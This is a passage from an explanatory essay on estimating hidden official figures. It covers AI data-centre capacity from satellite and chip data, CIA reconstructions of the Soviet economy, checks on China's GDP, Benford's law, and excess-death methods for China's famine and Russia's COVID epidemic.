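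The occupancy rate is uncertain because an average for 62 data centre projects at different stages may not describe Huawei's buildings. But even if every rack in the three buildings were full, the total would be only about 107,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Colossus 2. Huawei also has limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It therefore seems safe to conclude that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

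El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that official documents put the AI computing capacity of the whole Horinger zone at 146,000 petaflops. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. Huawei's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents would come to about 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, more than the official total for the entire zone. If the officials were counting 16-bit operations, which these chips perform at about half the speed, Huawei's share would be a more plausible 80,000. El Español does not say which precision the officials used, so their figure neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

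Epoch AI needed Chinese publications for this work, but not Huawei's cooperation. It used the occupancy rate, Huawei's descriptions of the servers, and a local government notice about the completion of another building. Someone with only the images could have estimated the cooling capacity but would have known less about what it was for.

### Undeclared data centres

Huawei had announced the Horinger campus, so nobody had to search China for it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how large an undeclared data centre would have to be for outsiders to find it. Their estimates assume that the owner makes no special effort to hide it:

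- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, satellites should detect most sites, because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size.
- At 1,000, or about 1 MW, the equipment looks much like that of an ordinary commercial building, and detection becomes much less reliable.
- At 100, nothing on the outside distinguishes the site.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed the four smaller ones. Better methods might lower the limit, and intelligence agencies may already have them.

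A classifier that recognises data centres in a sample might still be a poor way to search a country. Suppose it wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary large buildings. In a country with 500,000 such buildings, it would raise 500 false alarms, but there might be only a handful of undeclared sites to find. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres from images alone unless they already know where to look. This is compatible with Clymer's result, because checking a suspected building is much easier than searching a whole country.

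Chip sales data can put an upper limit on the size of an undeclared site without any search for it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were counted in the total for China, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million, which would be the most that any undeclared site could contain.

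This upper limit is real but very loose. The limit is 4.5 million chips if one counts only those that analysts have traced, and a million could fill a data centre comparable to Colossus 2. Satellite images are much more useful for ruling out a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, though they do not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

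### Who uses the computing capacity, and for what

AI developers often rent computing capacity from cloud companies under secret contracts, so even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity may not show which developer uses it. Epoch AI counts rented computing as the cloud company's in its ownership figures, according to its *FAQ*. It describes Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, which has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger.

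Estimates for a developer therefore depend partly on what it chooses to disclose. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts from the company's own totals of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The analysts had to judge what kind of power OpenAI meant, and concluded that it was most likely IT power. If OpenAI had published nothing, outsiders could still have estimated the capacity of Abilene, but OpenAI's total would have been much harder to estimate.

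Cooling units also do not show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI says that data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, and the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer users' questions. Capacity does limit how much training is possible. If Huawei used all of its estimated capacity at Horinger to train one model for 100 days, and the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 5.5 × 10^26 operations. Images of the site could not show whether Huawei had done this or had spent the 100 days serving customers. They would also be weak evidence of how good the model was, since developers with the same computing capacity can have very different data and training methods.

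## Contradictions inside official economic figures

Analysts also look for inconsistencies in the figures that governments do publish. A country's output, budget, taxes, fuel use and trade are connected, so a government that hides or alters one number has to adjust many others to keep them consistent, and it seldom adjusts them all.

The simplest check is subtraction, which Maksudov used to find infant mortality in Soviet Central Asia. The *residual* is what remains after subtracting the published parts from a published total. Here is an invented government budget:

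| Item | Billions |
|---|---|
| Published total spending | 500 |
| Industry, farming and transport | 200 |
| Education, health and pensions | 150 |
| Administration | 40 |
| Defence | 20 |
| Sum of the listed items | 410 |
| Residual | 90 |

The government admits to 20 billion for defence. The unexplained residual of 90 billion may be mostly military spending too, but it could also include police, foreign aid or reserves. Some military spending may be outside the residual, for example as industrial research in the first item. A small percentage error in the published total also becomes a much larger one in the residual. If the total is 10 billion too high, it is off by only 2%, but the residual is an eighth too large.

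Another check is to build an output index from physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and metres of cloth, and compare its growth with the official rate. Rising prices do not inflate this index, although factory managers can exaggerate tonnes as well as roubles.

Analysts can also compare two series that should move together, such as electricity use and industrial output, or one country's imports and its partners' exports. If they diverge, either one series is wrong or the relation between them has changed. The comparison does not show which, and much of the argument about China's growth has been about this question.

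### Rebuilding Soviet national product

The CIA relied mainly on the second check to estimate Soviet gross national product (GNP), a measure of a country's output close to GDP. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a sympathetic history by the former agency economist Noren, describes analysts searching Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers for scraps of information. The agency first tried to estimate price indexes and use them to remove inflation from spending. That mostly failed, so it measured the growth of each sector (industry, farming, transport and so on) and combined the results.

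The work had four main steps:

1. Collect output figures for each sector, mostly in physical quantities, and turn them into growth rates.
2. Value each sector's output in a base year. Soviet prices were a poor guide to cost, because planners set them. The analysts took out sales taxes and subsidies and replaced arbitrary profits with a uniform return on capital, as Mendelowitz (1990), in *Status of GAO's Review of Estimates of the Soviet Economy*, told the US Senate.
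3. Use those values as weights to combine the sectors' growth rates.
4. Compare the result with the official growth rate.

The third step is a weighted average:

growth of GNP = sum of (sector's share of base-year output × sector's growth)

Suppose industry makes up half of GNP and grows by 5%, farming makes up a fifth and grows by 1%, and everything else makes up the remaining 30% and grows by 3%. GNP then grows by 2.5 + 0.2 + 0.9, or 3.6%. If the official figure is 6%, the analyst has to explain a gap of 2.4 percentage points.

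The CIA estimated that Soviet industrial output grew by 8.6% a year in 1956–59 and 6.7% in 1960–63, about two percentage points below official claims. Soviet factories could charge much more for a slightly changed product, and the official index would count part of the price increase as growth. An index built from physical output avoids this but can understate growth by missing real improvements in quality.

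Part of the gap between the official Soviet growth rates and the CIA's came from the choice of prices rather than from dishonesty. Dikhanov (1999), in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, points out that measured growth depends heavily on which year's prices are used. For example, US machinery output grew by 7.1% a year between 1899 and 1939 at 1899 prices, but by only 1.7% a year at 1939 prices. The machines whose output grew fastest had also become much cheaper, so the old prices give them far more weight. For decades the Soviet Union valued its industrial output at the prices of 1926/27, when modern machinery was scarce and expensive. Dikhanov is surprised that the official growth rate for industry in 1913–50 was only about twice the CIA's, 7.2% a year against 3.7%.

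In 1987 the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Seliunin published their own reconstruction in the magazine *Novy Mir*. They estimated that Soviet national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, whereas the official figures implied nearly ninetyfold growth.

### From roubles to dollars

American politicians mostly wanted to know how large the Soviet economy was compared with their own. The official exchange rate was useless for this, so the CIA worked out what the same machine, coat or loaf cost in roubles and in dollars. It also bought Soviet goods and had American manufacturers appraise them.

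These ratios give two answers because each country tends to make more of what is cheap at home. Suppose the United States makes 10 tonnes of steel and 40 coats, and the Soviet Union makes 10 tonnes and 10 coats. In America a tonne of steel costs $2 and a coat $1, so American output is worth $60 and Soviet output $30, or 50% as much. In the Soviet Union a tonne of steel costs one rouble and a coat two, so American output is worth 90 roubles and Soviet output 30, or 33% as much. Neither answer is wrong. The Soviet share is higher in dollars because dollar prices give more weight to steel than rouble prices do, and steel is the good in which Soviet output matches American output.

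For 1955, the CIA put Soviet GNP at 53.4% of American GNP in dollars and 26.8% in roubles. It usually quoted the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which was 37.8%. A committee of outside economists, which the House Intelligence Committee asked to review the CIA's work in 1991, thought that a single average had little meaning and invited misunderstanding. *The Record Versus the Charges* (MacEachin, 1996) gives an example of such misunderstanding. A 1989 CIA paper became notorious for its statement that Soviet GNP had once been nearly 60% of the American level, although the dollar and rouble figures behind that number were more than 25 percentage points apart and most of the paper was about how badly the Soviet economy was doing.

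Mixing conversion methods produced a worse mistake. The CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987 put East Germany's GDP per person $100 above West Germany's. According to *The Tyrannical Numbers*, a chapter of MacEachin's study, one analyst had converted the East German figure by comparing prices, while another had converted the West German figure at the market exchange rate. The dollar was unusually strong that year. Another CIA handbook from the same year used one method for both countries and put West Germany 32% ahead. Anyone could have found the mistake by comparing the two publications, without knowing anything about East Germany.

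### How good the estimates were

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the CIA's best-known critic, said that the agency had thought the Soviet economy about three times as large as it turned out to be and had missed its decline. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) shows that the second charge is mostly wrong. The CIA expected rapid Soviet growth in the late 1950s, but in January 1964 it announced that growth had dropped from between 6% and 10% a year in the 1950s to under 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of that drop, and growth recovered somewhat, but the CIA's later estimates showed it falling in each successive period from the late 1960s to the early 1980s.

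The CIA's growth estimates still have a good reputation among specialists. The economic historian Angus Maddison called them the "best documented and most reasonable estimates we have". In the abstract of *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), he singles out growth rates as the CIA's particular achievement and regrets that harsh criticism helped to end the work in 1991. Noren also praises the agency's growth forecasts, but checks them against its own later estimates. A 1954 paper projected growth of 4.2% or 5.2% a year up to 1975, and the CIA later calculated 5.1%. If the CIA's method overstated growth, both the forecast and the later estimate could be too high.

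Some critics believed that the CIA overestimated Soviet growth. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, thought its estimates were too high by at least a couple of percentage points a year. Herbert Meyer, an assistant to the agency's director in the early 1980s, had visited the Soviet Union and argued that an economy with worsening shortages could not be growing by 3% a year. The CIA's figure for those years was slightly under 2%, and its analysts replied that GNP counts whatever a country makes, including tanks and coats that nobody wants. That is a fair answer to Meyer, since an economy can grow despite shortages if it produces more of the wrong things. But it does not address Wolf's concern about the quality of the goods, which is hard to measure with a physical index.

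The estimates of the Soviet economy's size were less accurate. The table gives Soviet output as a percentage of American output, using averages of the dollar and rouble comparisons where they are available.

| Source | Year | Soviet output, % of US |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1975 | 58 |
| Maddison's later figures | about 1975 | 45 |
| CIA | 1987 | 53 |
| Soviet statistical office, adjusted by Dikhanov | 1987 | 45.5 |
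| CIA | 1990 | 49 |
| International comparison project | 1990 | about 36 |
| Wolf | 1980s | 30 at most |
| Moynihan's charge, applied to the CIA's figure | 1989 | about 17 |

The international project, in which the Soviet Union first took part in 1990, found Soviet output *per person* to be 31.6% of the American level. The Soviet population was about 15% larger, so total output was 36% of the American level, as shown in the table. The CIA's ratios were between a sixth and a third higher than these later calculations, which is a substantial error but far less than a factor of three. A Soviet economy one sixth the size of America's would also have had great difficulty paying for armed forces that rivalled America's.

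The most likely cause is the difference in quality between Soviet and American goods. MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence who was defending the agency, concedes that it almost certainly failed to allow fully for this difference. If analysts treat a Soviet refrigerator as equal to an American one that lasts twice as long, they overstate Soviet output even if they count refrigerators accurately. The CIA itself warned in its papers that its ratios were upper bounds. Noren thinks realistic corrections would lower a ratio of 50% to no less than 40%, which is near Maddison's figure but well above Wolf's.

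The CIA tried an independent check, using a model that predicted GNP from physical indicators. The model gave $5,360 per person for 1980, compared with $5,600 from the price comparisons. This match is only limited reassurance, because physical indicators, like price comparisons, can miss poor quality.

The Soviet statistical office's figures on economic growth contradicted each other. According to Dikhanov, its comparisons in dollars showed Soviet national income rising from 58% of the American level in 1960 to 64% in 1987. The CIA also found that the ratio rose by about a tenth. But the office's published growth rates for those years were more than one and a half percentage points a year above American growth, which should have raised the ratio to nearly 90%. The office's comparison with the United States therefore supported the CIA's view of Soviet growth better than it supported the official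 growth rates.

Abraham Becker, an economist at RAND, reviewed the dispute in *Intelligence Fiasco or Reasoned Accounting?* (1994). MacEachin reads him as finding the presentation a more serious problem than the method. GAO, the US government's audit office, reached a similar practical conclusion in *Soviet Economy* (1991), which recommended that the CIA publish its comparison as a range, explain how it had calculated the range and collect new Soviet prices. A year earlier, according to Mendelowitz's testimony, the CIA had declined to give the auditors its experts' critiques or to meet them. The CIA never acted on the recommendations, and GAO closed them, noting that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

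### The defence burden

The Soviet Union published a single figure for defence in its budget, which was between 17 and 20 billion roubles for most of the 1970s and 1980s. Few people outside the country believed it. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the true figure for that year was 77.3 billion.

Before then, analysts had tried two methods. William Lee, a former CIA analyst, subtracted everything that went to civilian factories, households and exports from total Soviet machinery output, and counted most of the residual as weapons. This method had the same weakness as the invented budget. If total machinery output is 100 and civilian uses are 75, give or take 5, then weapons are 25, give or take 5, so an uncertainty of under 7% in civilian uses becomes one of 20% in weapons. If factories were also raising machinery prices without admitting it, the residual would grow even if the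 army bought nothing more. Noren notes that alternative calculations put real growth in Soviet defence spending at double-digit rates, and he thinks American spending would have been pushed much higher if people had believed them.

The CIA instead estimated the number of tanks, missiles and soldiers, largely from satellite photographs and other intelligence, and multiplied each number by what it thought the item cost in roubles. This method detects changes in the number of tanks well, but it depends on prices that the Soviet Union kept secret.

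In May 1976 the CIA announced that its prices had been badly wrong. It raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion, and the share of GNP from under 8% to between 11% and 13%. The increase in roubles was between 60% and 75%, though people often describe it as a doubling. The agency said only that it had received "an unusually large body of new information". According to later histories, this included reports from Soviet sources that total military spending was much higher than the CIA's own figure, so the analysts had to re-examine their prices.

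About 90% of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from the new prices, and hardly any from finding more weapons. Soviet forces were no stronger than the CIA had thought, but they had cost much more to build. This meant that the arms industry was less efficient than the CIA had believed and the burden on the rest of the country was heavier. Many in Congress and the Pentagon saw only that the number had jumped, and trusted the estimates less afterwards.

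The CIA's next large error was in the other direction, as it was slow to accept good evidence that Soviet defence spending was lower than it had estimated. After 1976 it went on saying that spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year. In 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that growth in total spending had slowed substantially. Noren says senior officials in the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted this finding because President Reagan was then building up American forces.

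Nobody has established the true burden of Soviet defense spending. Noren estimates 14% to 16% of GNP for 1960–90, in 1982 prices. Wolf thought it was closer to 25%, and Gorbachev reportedly received a secret briefing that put it at about a third of national income. Archives have not settled the matter. According to Trachtenberg, the historian Mark Harrison found a document that implied about 24% of GNP, but concluded after comments from colleagues that it was probably a forgery. Even Gorbachev's figure of 77.3 billion rubles, only about 9% of official GNP, is hard to use as ground truth, because the Soviet state could set the prices it paid for weapons below what they cost to make.

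### China's growth and its energy use

Chinese GDP figures have attracted the same suspicion, but the best-known argument there compares two series that should move together. In *What Is Happening to China's GDP Statistics?*, Thomas Rawski (2001) pointed out that official GDP grew by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while official energy use fell by 12.8%. Together these figures imply that energy use per unit of output fell by 30% in three years. Rawski thought that impossible, and noted that energy use had risen during earlier booms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He suggested that growth in 1998 had been at most about 2%, compared with the official 7.8%.

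Some of his critics replied that the energy figures were the faulty ones. In the late 1990s Beijing ordered tens of thousands of small coal mines to close, but many kept producing coal without reporting it. Jonathan Sinton's *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics* (2001) described how badly the coal data had deteriorated. Later revisions supported him: after new economic censuses, China's statisticians raised their estimates of coal use, which turned the fall of 12.8% into a rise of roughly 8%.

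Other critics argued that energy efficiency had really improved. In *What Is Driving China's Decline in Energy Intensity?*, Fisher-Vanden, Jefferson and colleagues (2004) studied about 2,500 large Chinese firms that used a lot of energy, and traced much of the saving to higher energy prices, research spending and changes of ownership. With the revised energy figures and the original growth rate, energy per unit of output fell by about 13% in three years, which is fast but believable for a country that was closing its most wasteful factories.

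Rawski had found a real contradiction but attributed most of the error to the wrong set of figures. This doesn't show that the GDP figures for those years were accurate, and many economists still think they were too high, but his main evidence no longer supports an estimate of 2%.

Chinese officials have made similar comparisons. According to a leaked embassy cable, Li Keqiang told the American ambassador in 2007 that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. Li was then the party secretary of Liaoning province and later became China's premier. His indicators suited Liaoning, which had a lot of heavy industry, but they suit China less well as services grow, because software companies and hospitals need much less electricity and almost no rail freight.

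### Local figures and tax records

For many years, the GDP figures of China's provinces added up to more than the national total. Local officials gained from high growth, so they had reason to exaggerate it. The National Bureau of Statistics reduced their numbers before using them. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019) asked whether the bureau had reduced them enough.

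"A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts" found that the National Bureau of Statistics' adjustments to local governments' figures had averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. The gap between local and national figures was in industry on the production side and in investment on the spending side. After 2008 local governments seemed to exaggerate more, but the bureau did not increase its adjustments to match.

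The economists used revenue from value-added tax to estimate what firms had produced. A local official can add a billion yuan to reported output at no cost, but he would have to pay the extra tax to make the tax records match, and most of that money would go to the central government. They concluded that official figures had overstated growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016, which would make the economy about 12% smaller than reported by the end of that period. Indicators that are harder for local officials to manipulate, such as electricity, freight, trade and night lights, also suggested that the national adjustment had been too small.

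Tax revenue is also an imperfect measure of growth. It falls when a government cuts rates, grants exemptions or lets firms deduct more, as China did in 2009 for the tax they paid on new equipment, and it changes with the amount of evasion. The estimate of 1.7 points therefore depends on how well the economists allowed for these changes, and the actual figure may well be somewhat higher or lower.

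Local exaggeration is well established, because several local governments have admitted to it. Liaoning said in January 2017 that it had falsified fiscal data for years, and a year later Inner Mongolia said that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Beijing has since taken over the calculation of provincial GDP. Now that one office produces both the provincial and the national figures, outsiders can learn much less from their agreement.

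### What households buy

Poor families spend a large share of their money on food, and the share falls as they get richer. Economists call this relation an *Engel curve*. *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu, 2016) uses it to test China's official figures for consumption and prices.

Suppose that a family with 10% more real spending than another in the same year devotes one percentage point less of it to food. If official figures show that average real spending then rose by 20%, the food share should have fallen by about two points. If it fell by only one, families behaved as though they were about 10% better off. They did spend the money, so prices probably rose more than officials reported. The actual calculation also allows for changes in the relative price of food, and it assumes that tastes stay the same, which is doubtful in a society changing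 as fast as China's.

Nakamura and colleagues found that China's official figures looked like a smoothed version of what had happened. In the 2000s, inflation was higher and consumption grew more slowly than officials reported. In the 1990s, when inflation was low, officials had overstated inflation and understated growth. Subtracting two points from every year's growth would therefore have made the errors for the 1990s worse.

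### How informative the national figures are

Purely invented Chinese GDP figures would not track data collected by foreigners. *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2021) compared Chinese statistics with other countries' records of their exports to China, which Beijing cannot edit. It found that Chinese statistics had become broadly more reliable over time as a guide to the economy's ups and downs. However, GDP itself added little to what a combination of other indicators already showed, and after 2013 it became implausibly steady while trade and the other indicators kept fluctuating.

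Carsten Holz (2014), in *The Quality of China's GDP Statistics*, also found no clear evidence that the national figures were false, but he thought statisticians had enough room for judgement to change the result without leaving any sign. Some economists who estimated China's growth from night lights even put it above the official rate. A defensible reading is that the national figures showed roughly where the economy was heading, but were less reliable for any single year and probably overstated growth in the decade after 2008.

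The disagreement over recent years is larger. China reported growth of 5.0% for both 2024 and 2025. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, added up its own estimates of consumption, investment and trade and got 2.4% to 2.8% for 2024 and 2.5% to 3% for 2025. Its strongest evidence is the collapse in property building. Official fixed-asset investment fell by 3.8% in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth in an economy that invests so much. The two official figures could both be right, because fixed-asset investment includes purchases of land and existing buildings, which GDP leaves out, and exports were growing strongly. Rhodium also has to make its own judgements about consumption of services, which is poorly measured. Growth was probably below 5%, but the exact figure is much less certain.

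These checks need published series, and China has been withdrawing them. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics that researchers and investors once used, on subjects from land sales and foreign investment to cremations and soy sauce. China resumed publishing the youth unemployment rate in January 2024 but excluded students, so the new figures could not be joined to the old series, which had ended at 21.3%. When a series disappears just after a bad month, there is some reason to suspect that later months were worse. But statistical offices also drop series because they are badly made or nobody uses them, so a disappearance alone is not good evidence of a hidden crisis.

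### First-digit tests

Analysts can also examine the digits of published figures without knowing anything about the economy behind them. In many large collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. *Benford's law* gives the expected share that begins with each digit d:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of figures, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in only 4.6%. Steady growth can produce this pattern. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 7% a year takes about ten years to reach 200, and its output begins with 1 the whole time, but it takes only about a year and a half to grow from 900 to 1,000. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly, so auditors use the law to choose which accounts to inspect.

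Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, applied the test to the deficit and debt figures that EU members had reported. Among euro countries, Greece's figures deviated most from the expected pattern, and Greece had indeed misreported its deficits. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the scandal was already public when the study appeared.

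Honestly reported figures can fail a Benford's law test. The law works best for figures that range over several powers of ten, and many economic figures do not. If every Chinese province reports growth between 5% and 9%, no growth rate will begin with 1, whether or not the provinces are lying. Reporting rules can also skew first digits. China's main industrial survey covers only firms with sales of at least 20 million yuan, so its sales figures will include more numbers beginning with 2 than the law predicts.

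Sample size also affects the result. Among 31 provincial figures, about nine should begin with 1, but chance could easily produce anything from five to 14, so the test would catch only the crudest fabrication. Among 100,000 company reports, an excess of only 400 numbers beginning with 1 would be statistically significant, and a little rounding could cause it.

False figures can also pass a Benford's law test. If a local government raises all its output figures by 10%, the first digits still follow the law, because multiplying every number by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged. However, comparing the figures with the government's tax receipts might expose the exaggeration.

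## Missing people in censuses and death records

Population figures have to fit together more exactly than economic ones. Everyone living in a country today was there at the last census, was born since or moved in since, and everyone who has disappeared since the last census has died or left. Demographers call this the *balancing equation*:

later population = earlier population + births − deaths + net migration

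If a government hides how many people died, or publishes a figure that nobody believes, an analyst can calculate the number of deaths by adding births and net migration (people who moved in minus people who moved out) to the population at the start of the period, then subtracting the population at the end. The analyst needs to know all four of those figures.

In an invented country, one census counts 10.0 million people and the next, ten years later, counts 10.8 million. Registrars recorded 3.0 million births in between, and 0.1 million more people left than arrived. The number of deaths must have been 10.0 + 3.0 − 0.1 − 10.8, or 2.1 million. The government reported 1.5 million, so 0.6 million deaths are missing from its figure.

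The missing deaths are calculated as a residual, so an error in any other term changes them by the same amount. If registrars missed 150,000 births, there were 3.15 million births and 2.25 million deaths, and 0.75 million deaths are missing instead of 0.6 million. Correcting for an omission of under 5% of births therefore raises the missing deaths by 25%. If the second census overlooked 1% of the population, about 109,000 of the people counted as missing deaths were still alive.

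The equation cannot reveal an error in the number of births. Every birth that registrars miss lowers the calculated number of deaths by one, whether the child lived or died. An analyst who doubts the birth register therefore needs another source for births.

### China's famine of 1958 to 1961

China took censuses in 1953 and 1964, before and after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming. The first counted about 583 million people and the second about 695 million. Few people moved in or out, so deaths between the two censuses roughly equalled births minus 112 million.

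Foreigners could make little use of this until the early 1980s, when the government released detailed census results and yearly birth and death rates. The official death rate was 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957, then 12.0, 14.6, 25.4 and 14.2 in the four famine years. If 10.8 was normal, the excess over the four years adds up to 23 per 1,000. In a population of around 660 million, that is about 15 million excess deaths.

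Chinese registrars had missed many deaths, and demographers could use the balancing equation to calculate how many only if they knew the true number of births. In 1982 interviewers asked more than 300,000 women about every child they had borne, including those who had died. Demographers used the answers to work out how many babies had been born in each year since the 1940s. They found that there had been more births than registrars had recorded, and therefore more deaths.

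The survey led Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, to raise his 1981 estimate of excess deaths from 16.5 million to 27 million. Ashton and colleagues estimated almost 30 million premature deaths in *Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984), and Judith Banister arrived at 30 million in 1987. The three later estimates are close, but they all depend on the same censuses and survey. If the women's memories were wrong, or if women who died in the famine had borne more or fewer children than those who survived to be interviewed, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

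Later totals still range from about 17 million to well over 30 million, partly because nobody knows what the death rate would have been without the famine. Raising the assumed normal rate by one per 1,000 lowers the estimate by about 2.6 million excess deaths over four years. The normal rate is hard to establish because mortality was falling in the 1950s and registration was changing.

Another reason is that the balancing equation gives the total number of deaths between two censuses but not their dates. Demographers have to divide the unregistered deaths between the famine years and the ordinary years around them. If registration broke down during the famine, when clerks were starving too and local officials had reason to hide deaths, more of the unregistered deaths belong to the famine years and the estimated toll is higher.

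Researchers have also used different data. In *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*, Peng used province-level data to estimate 23 million deaths. A later count from local histories came to 32.5 million. In *Lessons from China's Great Famine*, the journalist Yang Jisheng compared China's actual population with a trend line and attributed the shortfall to 36 million deaths and 16 million births that never took place. His death toll depends heavily on how the shortfall is divided between deaths and missing births. If five million more of the missing people had never been born, the toll would fall to 31 million with no change in the total population. Yang also doubts the official population figures behind his calculation.

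Li Chengrui, a former head of China's statistical bureau, put deaths in the Great Leap famine at 22 million, the average of Coale's 27 million and a Chinese demographer's 17 million. Averaging makes sense when errors are as likely to be high as low, but these two estimates differed largely over how many deaths had gone unregistered, and one of them may have been wrong about that. The estimates that use the 1982 survey seem more trustworthy than the lower ones, because that survey is the only source on births that did not depend on registrars.

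### The ages of the Soviet children who died

A census is little help in measuring infant mortality, because a baby who is born and dies between two censuses appears in neither. After the Soviet government stopped publishing its infant mortality rate, foreigners who wanted to know it had to work with registered deaths.

According to the CIA, Davis and Feshbach could cover only the years up to 1975. But *Report throws new light on infant mortality*, a 1981 newspaper article, gave Soviet rates of 26 per 1,000 in 1971 and 36 in 1976. The official rates, published later, were 22.9 and 31.4. Raising both by 14%, roughly the share of infant deaths that the Soviet definition left out, gives 26 and 36, so somebody abroad had evidently worked out the official rate for 1976 almost exactly.

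It was harder to tell whether more babies were dying or registrars were recording more of the deaths. A critical letter in The New York Review of Books noted that between 1970–71 and 1975–76 infant mortality rose by 36%, but the death rate of children aged one to four fell by 5%. Worsening food, housing or medical care should have killed more toddlers too. Registrars in a remote village were much more likely to miss the death of a newborn than that of a three-year-old, so better registration would have raised the infant rate and left the other almost unchanged.

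This is good evidence for the registration explanation, but it doesn't exclude a real rise, because worse maternity care or infections spreading in crowded nurseries would mostly harm babies. The data for individual republics, which Moscow released in the late 1980s, also favour the registration explanation, since the rise was largest in the least developed republics. Together with the gap between town and countryside, they suggest that better registration caused most of the rise.

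By 1989 infant mortality was no longer a secret subject in the USSR. *Infant mortality in the USSR*, an article in a Soviet paediatric journal, reported that the country ranked 60th in the world.

### Excess deaths in Russia's COVID-19 epidemic

In 2020 Russian registrars recorded nearly every death, but the authorities attributed relatively few of them to COVID-19. Analysts could avoid the question of what each person had died of by counting excess deaths:

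excess deaths = registered deaths − deaths expected from earlier years

Russia's coronavirus headquarters reported about 57,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Rosstat, the federal statistics agency, registered about 2.14 million deaths from all causes that year, compared with 1.80 million in 2019. The increase of about 340,000 is about six times the headquarters' count. Rosstat later linked about 160,000 of the 2020 deaths to the virus.

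Dmitry Kobak, a statistician at the University of Tübingen, put the excess slightly higher, at around 360,000. Russian mortality had been falling for years, so he expected fewer deaths in 2020 than in 2019. By the end of 2021 the excess had passed a million, while the headquarters reported about 309,000 COVID-19 deaths.

Some of these people did not die of COVID-19. Full hospitals turn away patients with heart attacks, and lockdowns change the number of road accidents and cases of flu. But such effects would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 300,000 deaths in 2020. The choice of baseline matters much less here than for China's famine, because Rosstat had published reliable totals for the years before the pandemic. Using 2019 as the baseline instead of Kobak's trend changes the estimate by only about 20,000 deaths.

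### Daily counts that vary too little

Kobak also tested the official toll without using any other data on deaths. If people die independently of one another, the number of deaths on a given day follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a country averages about 800 deaths a day, the standard deviation of its daily count should therefore be √800, or about 28. Real counts usually vary more, because infections come in waves and offices close at weekends.

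Suppose a country reports 795, 791, 799, 786, 793, 790 and 797 deaths on seven successive days. The mean is 793, but the standard deviation is only about 4. If the true average was the same all week, chance would produce a week this regular about once in 15,000 weeks. Kobak searched for such weeks in the figures countries had reported to the World Health Organization and found 21 countries, including Russia, whose counts were significantly too regular. Excess deaths showed that most of the 21 had badly undercounted their dead.

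Whether the test detects a false count depends on how the government lowered it. If officials divide every day's deaths by five, a country with 1,000 deaths a day will report 200. The standard deviation falls from about 32 to about 6, when chance alone should give about 14, so the test detects the change. A check against Benford's law would not. But if doctors put another cause on four out of five death certificates, the number of remaining deaths still varies randomly from day to day. The reported count varies as much as an accurate count of the same size, so the test doesn't detect the change.

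Small counts are hard to test. *Reliability of COVID-19 data and government policies* (2022) applied a related test but could conclude little about Ethiopia because the country never reported more than 49 deaths in a day.

A researcher can also compare a country's figures with those of other countries instead of with pure chance. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (2020) did this and found that Russia's and Turkey's counts were 10 to 100 times less noisy than the pattern in other countries would predict. Russia's counts still varied somewhat more than a Poisson distribution requires, so the only evidence against them is that no other country with about three million infections had such smooth figures. An unusually orderly reporting system could conceivably produce such figures. Neither comparison gives the true number of infections or deaths.

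### Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine

The Russian government does not publish the number of its soldiers killed in Ukraine. The defence ministry's last total, from September 2022, was 5,937. Since then, two Russian news outlets in exile, Mediazona and Meduza, have worked with the BBC's Russian service to estimate the number.

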